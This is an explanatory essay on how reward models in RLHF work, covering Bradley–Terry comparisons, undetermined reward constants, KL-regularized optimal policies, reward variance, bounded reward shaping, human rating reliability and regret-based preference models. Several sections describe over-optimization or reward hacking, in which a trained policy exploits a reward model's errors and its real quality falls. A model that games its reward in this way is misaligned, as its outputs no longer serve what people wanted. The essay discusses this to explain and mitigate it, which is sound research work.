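The slot-machine experiments never changed the models' parameters, or weights. The models' only information about the machines came from the record in the prompt. Preference training, by contrast, changes the weights, and the finished model usually answers without any record of the comparisons. The slot-machine results therefore don't show how preference training stores value.

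Hayes and colleagues also tested gemma-7b, a model trained only to predict text. With explicit comparisons, it chose the locally better machine 91% of the time, whereas an ideal agent would have done so 62.5% of the time. This bias was present without preference training, so preference training can't be its source.

For the weights, we can at least work out what a very simple policy would do. Suppose a policy has one logit per option and is trained by policy gradient on options with rewards of 10 and 8 in one context and 3 and 1 in another. As in the earlier two-answer example, the average update depends on the reward gap, which is 2 in both pairs. If the logits start equal and both pairs get the same amount of training, the average updates give the 10 and the 3 the same high logit and the 8 and the 1 the same low one. If the policy were then offered the 8 and the 3, it would choose the 3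 as reliably as it chooses the 10 over the 8, even though the algorithm used the raw amounts.

Klein and colleagues rejected policy-gradient learning as an explanation of their human results because people would have to learn a new policy for each new pair. That is true if the policy stores a separate probability for every pair. If it instead stores one logit per option, the learned logits carry over to new pairs, and the average updates predict all three results in the table: no preference after equal gaps, and a preference for the symbol with the larger gap otherwise. However, Klein and colleagues fitted an actor–critic model, which learns a policy with the help of a learned baseline, and it predicted people's first choices poorly.

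A language model is much less constrained than this toy policy. Its weights are shared across prompts, so it may learn which features good answers have in common, and those features could lead it to choose the 8. An experimenter could test this by training a model on options in separate contexts, then offering it the 8 and the 3 with no record in the prompt. The options would have to be invented so that the model couldn't already know their value. The training would need numerical rewards, because comparisons within each pair can't show which pair is better.

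## Reward models learned from comparisons, from Atari games to chat assistants

In standard RLHF, developers train the reward model only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, then use its scores as ordinary numerical rewards. The comparisons don't fully determine those scores, and whether this matters depends on how developers use them.

### Clips of robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this approach practical for large neural networks. They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the better clip, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell, taking about 3 to 5 seconds per judgement. While the agent practised, the system kept sending them new clips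 and refitting the reward model to their answers.

The reward model gives a score $\hat r$ to each moment, and the totals for the two clips predict the judge's choice:

$$P(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{\,1}}{\exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{\,1} + \exp \sum_t \hat r_t^{\,2}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the total reward of each clip in place of the score of a single answer. It assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, which is open to question. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that judges answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however large the gap in reward is.

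Both clips in a pair are the same length, so a constant added to the score of every moment cancels here too. The researchers therefore shifted the scores to an average of zero before training the agent. They also rescaled them to a fixed standard deviation, 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. The comparisons determine the spread, since doubling every score changes the predicted frequencies, but rescaling discards this information. Other training settings, such as the learning rate, then determine how much a given gap counts.

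The constant would still have mattered if a robot could end an episode early by falling over. Christiano and colleagues gave every episode the same length so that the agent could not learn about the task from when episodes ended. The fixed length also made the constant harmless.

The robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than the one trained on the true reward, because judges favoured any progress towards passing another car. In Q\*bert, the agent never got past the first level. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

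In one test, Christiano and colleagues had a program supply the true total reward of each clip instead of comparisons, and trained the reward model to predict that number by minimizing the squared error. They also trained it on error-free comparisons generated from the same true rewards. For the robots, comparisons worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information. The researchers suggest that the robots' rewards varied so much in size that predicting them was a hard regression problem. In the Atari games, they had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so the model effectively had to predict only its sign. The two kinds of training gave clearly different results in these games, but neither was consistently better.

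This result concerns how easily a network learns from each kind of label. The program's totals were exact, so the test doesn't show how well human ratings would have worked. It also isn't evidence that the agent itself needs a relative reward, because both kinds of training produced a reward model that scored each moment separately.

### The missing zero

For language models, each prompt has its own undetermined constant. Suppose a reward model gives two poems scores of 3 and 1, and two answers to a medical question scores of 2 and 0. Medical scores of 12 and 10 would fit the judges' choices equally well, but the worse medical answer would then outscore the better poem. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, write this constant as $C(x)$, which can be any function of the prompt.

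A trained reward model still gives every answer a score, so it ranks poems against medical answers. The training data don't determine that ranking, so it depends on other things, such as the network's initial parameters and how it generalizes between similar prompts.

Comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale, so developers have chosen a zero point themselves. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a reward model for summaries of Reddit posts, which the researchers shifted after training so that the human-written summaries in their data scored 0 on average. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the same convention for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 comparisons, all between answers to that prompt. The researchers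 then added a constant to the reward so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average.

A positive score then means "better than a typical human answer" only on average over prompts, because shifting every score by the same constant can't correct errors that differ between prompts. If the model scores medical answers 9 points too high relative to poetry, it still does so after the shift, so a medical answer that scores 5 may be worse than what a labeller would have written.

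Asking judges to compare answers to different prompts would provide the missing information, up to one constant for the whole data set. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, tried this and found that it produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. They attribute the improvement mainly to easier judgments, rather than to the missing information. Two answers from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes them hard to judge, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more. In one of their worked examples, a judge labels 67% of pairs correctly, and this rises to 84% if the variance of the answers' quality is ten times as large.

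They checked this explanation by sampling ten answers to each prompt and varying which two they compared. When they used the two middle-ranked answers, comparisons within prompts often produced a useless reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a lot. When they used the best and worst answers, comparisons across prompts made little difference.

However, the judge in these experiments was another reward model, with errors added. It had a score for every answer to every prompt, so a comparison between a poem and a medical answer always had a correct result. People may have no consistent view about which of the two is better.

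### How much a gap is worth

In ordinary RLHF, the lack of a fixed zero in the learned reward does limited harm, because the best policy under a KL penalty depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. For one prompt, let $J(\pi)$ be the usual objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

Define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by the total $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

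$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Solving this for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Adding $C(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator of $\pi^*$ and its normalizer $Z$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, which cancels, so $\pi^*$ doesn't change. Methods that train on comparisons without a reward model start from the same formula for $\pi^*$.

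The sizes of the gaps don't cancel. For two answers to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_0)} = e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_0))/\beta}\;\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0)}.$$

A gap of 2 therefore multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 7.4 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 55 when $\beta = 0.5$. If there are only two answers and the reference model gives the better one a probability of 10%, the best policy gives it 45% when $\beta = 1$ and 86% when $\beta = 0.5$.

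Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers' rewards differ by 2, judges prefer the better one about 88% of the time, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. When $\beta = 1$, training to the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds of producing the better answer rather than the other by the judges' odds. The reward is relative because it has no fixed zero, but the gaps between rewards have definite sizes, and $\beta$ determines how strongly they affect the trained model.

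### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

The formula describes where training ends up if it runs for long enough. Gaps also affect how quickly it gets there, as Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Developers usually evaluate a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it puts in the right order. Razin and colleagues instead studied the variance of its scores over the answers that the policy actually produces:

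$$\mathrm{Var}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\right],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers from the policy. The right-hand side contains only gaps, so a reward shift doesn't affect it.

Suppose a policy writes answer A half the time, answer B almost as often and an excellent answer C once in a million attempts. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 1 ranks them correctly, but it gives policy-gradient training a very weak signal, because A and B make up nearly all the samples and their scores differ by only 0.01. Raising B's score to 0.90 keeps the order the same but makes the variance of the reward about 1,600 times as large.

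Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount has a lower bound proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the bound ten times as long. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores. They also proved, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each answer, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that misranks nearly every pair is fast. The inaccurate model works because it gives one good answer a much higher score than everything else. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models are effective for training and others are not.

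To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models. They used an existing high-quality reward model in place of human preferences, so they could measure the true reward exactly. They put all the scores on a common scale, since multiplying every score by 10 would raise the variance a hundredfold without separating the answers any better. They made one reward model by shrinking the gaps between the true reward's scores, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. Another had a variance of 0.63 but ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly. Training with the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training with the less accurate ones.

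For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward model even beat training on the true reward, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training on a learned reward, though, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, because the policy was exploiting the reward model's errors. Variance measures only how strongly a reward model influences the policy, not whether that influence is in the right direction. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was inaccurate and didn't produce the largest rise in the true reward.

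The correlation between variance and the rise in true reward after one pass was 0.83, and it was 0.94 when variance was averaged with accuracy. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so they are better evidence that accuracy is not enough than of how much variance matters in general.

Because the variance depends on which answers the policy generates, the same reward model can work well for one policy and fail with another. Razin and colleagues also found this in practice, as the best of the four public reward models differed between language models. How well a score works as a training signal therefore depends partly on the learner, as it did for Premack's reinforcers, though the reason here is statistical.

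### When order is enough

Sun and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly. They call this requirement order consistency, meaning that a truly better answer should always get a higher score. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward satisfies it, however much it distorts the differences between scores.

The two papers disagree mostly because they address different uses of reward models. Sun and colleagues tested reward models with best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers (500 in their experiments) and the software keeps the one with the highest score. No parameters change, and only the order of the scores can affect which answer is kept. Razin and colleagues agree that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose.

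The table shows the difference for a policy that gives three answers, A, B and C, equal probability. It lists each answer's probability under the best policy with $\beta = 1$ and under best-of-N sampling with $N = 4$.

| Scores of A, B and C | Best policy under the KL penalty | Best of four samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
| 10, 11, 12 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
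| 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 30%, 33%, 37% | 1%, 19%, 80% |
| 0, 1, 6 | 0.2%, 0.7%, 99.1% | 1%, 19%, 80% |

All four sets of scores are order-consistent, so best-of-N sampling gives the same results with each. Only the shift in the second row leaves the KL-regularized policy unchanged. Without a KL penalty, unlimited training would put all the probability on C in every row, so order would again be enough in principle. In practice, training is short, and one set of parameters has to serve every prompt. If an update helps with one prompt and hurts with another, the sizes of the score gaps determine which effect outweighs the other.

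If only order matters, the Bradley–Terry model is optional. Sun and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary classifier that scores one answer at a time, predicting whether that answer won its comparison. The score is still relative because it reflects the answer's chance of beating a random opponent. In more than 12,000 runs with simulated judges, classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry models at best-of-N sampling, except when judges mislabelled fewer than 10% of pairs. Sun and colleagues didn't train policies with these reward models because that many reinforcement-learning runs would have required too much computation.

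Learning accurate absolute scores also helps a reward model order pairs correctly. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing a reward model's squared error on individual scores lowers an upper bound on how often it misorders pairs. However, correct order does not guarantee accurate scores. The scores 10, 11 and 12 in the table have the same order as 0, 1 and 2, but each is wrong by 10.

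### Centring and bounding rewards

If gap sizes matter, errors in them matter too, and training pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports an early demonstration, in which researchers trained policies with progressively weaker KL penalties and asked people to compare their summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but stronger optimization made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with what people preferred. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking.

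Wang and colleagues trace part of the problem to how Bradley–Terry scores treat answers that are already good. Suppose judges prefer answer A to a reference answer 99% of the time, and answer B to the same reference answer 99.9% of the time. The formula puts B about 2.3 points above A, so training with $\beta = 1$ multiplies B's odds relative to A by 10. If the reference answer is good, people would hardly notice the difference between A and B, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

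The factor of 10 also depends on the formula. Sun and colleagues show that assuming a logistic distribution for the differences between judges' errors gives the Bradley–Terry model, while assuming a normal distribution gives Thurstone's, another standard model. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case of a more general probabilistic model. If we scale the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models to agree on close calls, Thurstone's turns the same two frequencies into a factor of about 3.4. The scores therefore depend most on assumptions in the gaps between very good answers.

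Wang and colleagues' remedy is to replace the score by

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\bigl(r(x,y) - r_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $r_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The expression inside the logarithm is the predicted chance that the answer beats the reference. Far below the reference, $u$ rises almost one for one with the score, so bad answers still get a strong push to improve. Above it, $u$ flattens out. B's odds relative to A now rise by a factor of only 1.01, and with $\beta = 1$ no answer that beats the reference can gain more than a factor of 2 over another that does.

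Subtracting the reference score is essential here because the curve's effect depends on where zero is, and comparisons don't determine that. Without the subtraction, the two medical answers would end up 0.57 apart if scored 2 and 0, but only 0.00004 apart if given the equally valid scores of 12 and 10. The reference sets a zero for each prompt, which in effect defines "good" as better than a chosen alternative. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and used the 85th percentile of their scores.

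The transformation also changes what happens when developers add up scores for several qualities. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw scores add up to the same total, because the second answer's excellent harmlessness score makes up for its poor helpfulness score. After the transformation, the sum reflects the chance that an answer beats the reference on both qualities, if the two judgements are independent, so the first answer's odds rise by a factor of 1.8 relative to the second. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, adding transformed scores gave larger improvements than adding raw scores at every strength of KL penalty. With raw scores, performance also declined as the policy moved far from its starting point.

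Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use the predicted chance of beating a reference answer as the reward:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

This reward, called Preference as Reward, always lies between 0 and 1. If an error in the reward model puts a nonsensical answer 20 points above a sensible one, the best policy under raw scores with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the nonsensical answer's odds by about 485 million. With the bounded reward, the factor can't exceed about 2.7.

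Fu and colleagues compared several ways of reshaping the reward by training Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, with each one for one pass through the data. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared each trained model's answers to the test instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0 with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The table gives the win rates, corrected for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
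|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score minus running mean, divided by running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid of the centred score, as Wang and colleagues proposed | 48% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67% |
| Preference as Reward | 71% |

The fifth method uses the same formula as range adaptation in people, but its range covers the whole training run instead of one context. The second and third methods fail, which shows that subtracting an average is not enough. Clipping imposes a ceiling, but the ceiling can rise with the policy's average score.

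A win rate near zero for the raw score means training had badly damaged the model, so it is a weak baseline. Fu and colleagues found that a KL penalty ten times as strong reduced the damage, as did a simple cap on the reward, and stopping earlier would also have helped. The middling result for Wang and colleagues' method conflicts with their own experiments, but the two groups used different models, data and ways of setting the reference. The comparison is better evidence for limiting extreme rewards than for any particular curve.

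Bounded rewards also helped with other language models, including one with 9 billion parameters, when the training algorithm used a critic. A critic is a second network that learns to predict the reward, and its predictions serve as the baseline. Very large rewards make these predictions unstable, and the errors carry over into the policy's updates. Bounding the reward helped less with group relative policy optimization, which has no critic and takes its baseline from a group of sampled answers. Some of the damage that looks like over-optimization may therefore come from a poorly estimated baseline, which is easier to learn when rewards are bounded.

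## What human ratings and comparisons measure

Experiments that collected both ratings and comparisons only partly support a common and plausible argument for training on comparisons, which is that people find them easier than ratings and make them more consistently. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation, that a judge who rates things one at a time, unlike one who compares them, has to keep a scale in working memory, where it can drift.

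### Judging translations

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) had university students judge 800 machine translations of sentences from TED talks. Sixteen students rated translations from 1 to 5, and 14 chose between two translations of the same sentence or said they had no preference. Some items appeared twice, to test whether each student gave the same answer both times. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

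| Agreement | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Of each judge with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Between judges | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between judges, ratings standardized | 0.28 | – |
| The same, without inconsistent judges | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| The same, without disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

The students were more consistent with themselves when comparing translations than when rating them, as the common claim predicts, but with so few judges the difference could easily be due to chance. They also found comparing slightly easier, but it didn't make them agree with each other more often. One reason may be that two flawed translations give judges more to disagree about. If one translation is more fluent and the other more accurate, a judge who always prefers fluency and a judge who always prefers accuracy will choose differently, even though each is consistent.

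*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence that ratings are more reliable. But those figures come from the 8 most consistent raters and the 5 most consistent comparers. Removing disputed translations, instead of keeping only the most consistent people, gives comparisons a slightly higher figure. The two methods therefore seem about equally reliable here.

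Standardizing means subtracting the judge's average from each rating and dividing by the spread of that judge's ratings. A 4 from a judge who averages 4.5 then counts as below average. Ratings became more reliable once the researchers discarded their absolute level and compared each one with the same judge's other ratings.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons, and used them to improve a translation system. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with ratings and to 27.8 with comparisons. They attribute the advantage of ratings partly to reliability, but unreliable judges can't be the main reason, because noise-free simulated judgements produced almost the same scores, 28.2 and 27.8. Which signal is easier to learn from probably depends on the task, since Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots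 learned better from comparisons than from exact totals.

### Rating and comparing the same answers

A fair test for chat assistants needs both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators first rated two answers to a prompt, then said which was better and by how much (slightly better, better or much better).

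Before any filtering, the agreement score for the comparisons was only 0.49. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which those three still differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Agreement on the remaining comparisons was 0.88, against 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings, but because of this filtering, the higher score is little evidence of how reliably people compare answers in general.

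The two kinds of judgement mostly agreed. The difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of the preference, though annotators who had just rated both answers may have wanted to be consistent. Comparisons were more sensitive to small differences, since 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings still had a preferred answer. But ratings can record that both answers are poor. The comparison form had an option for this, "Neither response is valid", but the researchers excluded annotations that used it from the training data.

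They then trained versions of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The weighted version multiplies the training loss by 1, 2 or 3, so a pair with a "much better" answer counts three times as much as one with a "slightly better" answer. It performs almost as well as training on ratings, which suggests that ordinary comparisons did worse because they omit the size of the difference. The benchmark measures only whether a model puts two answers in the right order, so these results don't show whether ratings gave the reward model a meaningful zero.

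### Praise that depends on the learner

Even if judges agree, we can't tell from that what they are judging. A trainer who says "good" might mean that an action is good in itself, or that it is better than what the learner usually does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan et al., 2017) found that trainers' praise depends on how the learner currently behaves. Their praise therefore resembles an advantage more than a fixed reward.

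Suppose a robot dog can fetch the ball, bring the wrong toy or lie down, and these are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to its trainer. Early in training, it does them 10%, 10% and 80% of the time, so its average is 0.15. Later it fetches the ball 98% of the time and does each of the others 1% of the time, so its average is 0.985. If the trainer's feedback is the advantage, it changes as follows:

| Action | Feedback early in training | Feedback later |
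|---|---|---|
| Fetches the ball | +0.85 | +0.015 |
| Brings the wrong toy | +0.35 | −0.485 |
| Lies down | −0.15 | −0.985 |

A program that treats this feedback as fixed reward can unlearn fetching. Suppose it keeps an estimate of each action's reward, moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new piece of feedback, and favours the action with the highest estimate. It soon settles on fetching, and the trainer comes to give little praise for it. After nine more fetches, the estimate for fetching has fallen from 0.85 to 0.34. The estimate for bringing the wrong toy is still 0.35, because the dog has hardly done that since early in training, when it earned praise. The program now prefers the wrong toy. Criticism soon lowers that estimate, but the estimate for fetching keeps falling too, so the dog can lapse several times.

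A policy-gradient method can avoid this by replacing the reward minus the baseline in its update formula with the feedback. Fading praise then makes the updates smaller, and the dog keeps fetching. MacGlashan and colleagues based their algorithm, COACH, on this idea.

The same problem could affect stored ratings of a language model's answers. If judges grade against what they have come to expect, an early version's answer rated 4 may be worse than a later version's answer rated 3. Judges may also be trying to teach the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Treiman and colleagues in which annotators changed their judgements when they believed those judgements would train a system, sometimes overriding their own opinions to instil a norm.

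### Summed reward and regret

A similar question arises when people compare stretches of behaviour instead of single answers. The usual method, which Christiano and colleagues used for robots and Atari games, assumes that people prefer the clip with the larger total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible.

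Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward an agent can still collect from situation $s$ onwards. If actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip that starts at $s_0$ and ends at $s_n$ is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Bigl(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Bigr).$$

The bracket contains the reward the agent collected during the clip plus the most it can still get afterwards. Regret is therefore how far this total falls short of what the agent would have got by acting perfectly from the start of the clip. The regret model replaces the total reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret.

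In one example, an agent in a maze receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will choose each half the time. If the agent starts 10 steps from the goal, $V^*(s_0)$ is −10. Two steps towards the goal leave it 8 steps away, and the regret is $-10 - (-2 - 8) = 0$. Two steps away leave it 12 steps from the goal, and the regret is $-10 - (-2 - 12) = 4$. The regret model predicts that people will choose the clip that moves towards the goal 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

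Another of Knox and colleagues' examples compares a clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall with a clip of a car that avoids a crash by scraping along the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward, because scraping the wall reduces the reward and the first car hasn't crashed yet. Most people would presumably still prefer the second clip.

When luck is involved, regret measures the quality of the decision. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high total reward, but it still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet. An action's regret is the negative of its optimal advantage, which compares the action with the best one available. The advantage in the robot dog example instead compares an action with the learner's current average. Under the regret model, a perfect fetch always scores 0 and a mistake always scores below 0, however much the dog has improved, because the comparison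 doesn't depend on the learner.

To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants a delivery game. A van moved around a grid, paying for each step, and earned \$50 for reaching its destination or lost \$50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. They scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual choices a higher probability. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, corresponding to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret was the better model, but it still left most of the variation in people's choices unexplained.

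A second test supports the same conclusion without assuming either formula. Among pairs whose total rewards differed by the same amount, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, so total reward can't be all that people consider. However, the participants had just learned the game's exact rewards and practised playing it, and judges with less expertise may be worse at recognizing the best behaviour.

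The regret model, the better of the two, also needed less data. Reward functions learned under it produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, though both models always did so with large sets. For two complete answers to one prompt, the models make identical predictions because both answers start from the same point and nothing follows them.

### When adding a constant changes the task

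For single answers, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing on average, but in the maze it can reverse the task. With a reward of −1 per step, an agent that leaves after 5 steps collects −5 and one that wanders for 100 steps collects −100, so the best policy is to leave quickly. If 2 is added to the reward for each step, leaving after 5 steps earns +5 and wandering for 100 earns +100, so the best policy is to stay in the maze as long as possible.

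Under the summed-reward model, comparisons between two-step clips inside the maze can't distinguish these two reward functions, because the shift adds 4 to both totals. It therefore mattered that Christiano and colleagues gave every episode the same length. Under the regret model, the shift would change people's choices because leaving the maze would become a mistake.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 which additions to a reward are always safe. Give every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with a potential of 0 at the end of the task. Then add to the reward for each step

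$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode, each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so everything cancels except $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't affect its starting situation, so the best policy stays the same. They also proved that any other kind of addition changes the best policy in some task.

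Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every episode has the same length. With no discounting, a potential that adds 2 at every step must equal −2 times the number of steps left. When episode length is fixed, that number depends only on the time, so such a potential exists. No such potential exists if the agent can decide when to leave, because the number of steps left then depends on its later choices.

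### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) showed that if people compare clips by regret but the algorithm assumes that they add up rewards, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The algorithm then mistakenly treats this approximation as a reward.

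With a perfect approximation, this would do no harm. Ng, Harada and Russell had identified $V^*$ as an especially useful potential, and shaping the reward with it turns the reward into the optimal advantage. When the agent is 10 steps from the goal in the maze, the reward for a step towards the goal changes from −1 to $-1 - 9 + 10 = 0$, and the reward for a step in the wrong direction changes from −1 to $-1 - 11 + 10 = -2$. The best route stays the same but is easier to learn, because each step's reward already shows whether the step was right. In the researchers' simulations, agents did learn faster from the learned advantage than from the true reward.

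The missing constant causes the problem. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, a step towards the goal might score +1.5 and a step away −0.5. An agent can then gain 1 point every two steps by moving back and forth forever instead of leaving. Values that are too low are harmful in tasks where the agent should keep going, because they make it end the task early.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 training runs on small grids. In each, they compared an agent that accumulated the learned values as rewards with one that took the action with the highest learned value at every step. The constant doesn't affect the second agent, since adding 1.5 to every action's value doesn't change which is highest. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict the better agent from the sign of the best loop's total and whether the task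 ought to end. In the other two, both agents did nearly as well as possible.

They also found that letting clips continue after the task ended, with a fixed reward of 0 for each extra step, partly fixed the problem. In the maze, a three-step clip might then contain one step to the exit and two extra steps. Adding 2 to the reward for each step inside the maze raises this clip's total by only 2, but raises the total for three steps inside the maze by 6, so the constant no longer cancels. This change moved the highest learned value in each situation closer to 0, where it should be. A program generated all the comparisons in these simulations from regret, so they show what follows if people judge by regret but provide no new evidence that people do.

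The distinction also matters for chat assistants. Developers commonly train each reply in a conversation as if it were a separate task, ignoring the scores of later replies. If the reward model's score is a reward, this is hard to justify, because a question that clarifies what the user wants might get a low reward itself but lead to a much better answer. If the score is an optimal advantage, it already includes the benefit of that later answer, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The training code is the same under both interpretations. The advantage interpretation is more coherent, but it requires judges to consider where a conversation is going when they compare two replies, and the delivery game can't be used to check whether they do.

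### Changing how people compare

Developers could also accept whichever model their algorithm assumes and encourage people to follow it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with the delivery game.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's total reward and 43 others saw its regret, but neither group was told to use the numbers. Compared with 42 people who saw only the clips, both groups' choices moved towards the quantity they were shown. This method wouldn't work in practice, because anyone who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward function.

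Next, the researchers taught 10 people to calculate regret and another 10 to calculate total reward. Both groups' choices again moved in the intended direction. The regret group's comparisons also produced better reward functions, but the total-reward group's comparisons produced worse ones, even though they now fitted the algorithm's assumption more closely. The researchers attribute the worse result to information that the algorithm needs but total-reward comparisons leave out, such as the constant.

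In the delivery game, people learned to judge clips by either total reward or regret. They then judged clips of a spaceship game with different rewards. Training on total reward carried over to the new game, but training on regret did not. Fatigue may be the reason, since the group trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating. That group also had less room to improve, because untrained people already followed the regret model more closely than people trained on total reward followed the total reward model.

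The easiest change was to reword the question. One group of nine answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The second question produced a small but statistically significant shift in choices towards total reward. The third shifted them towards regret, but that shift could be due to chance.

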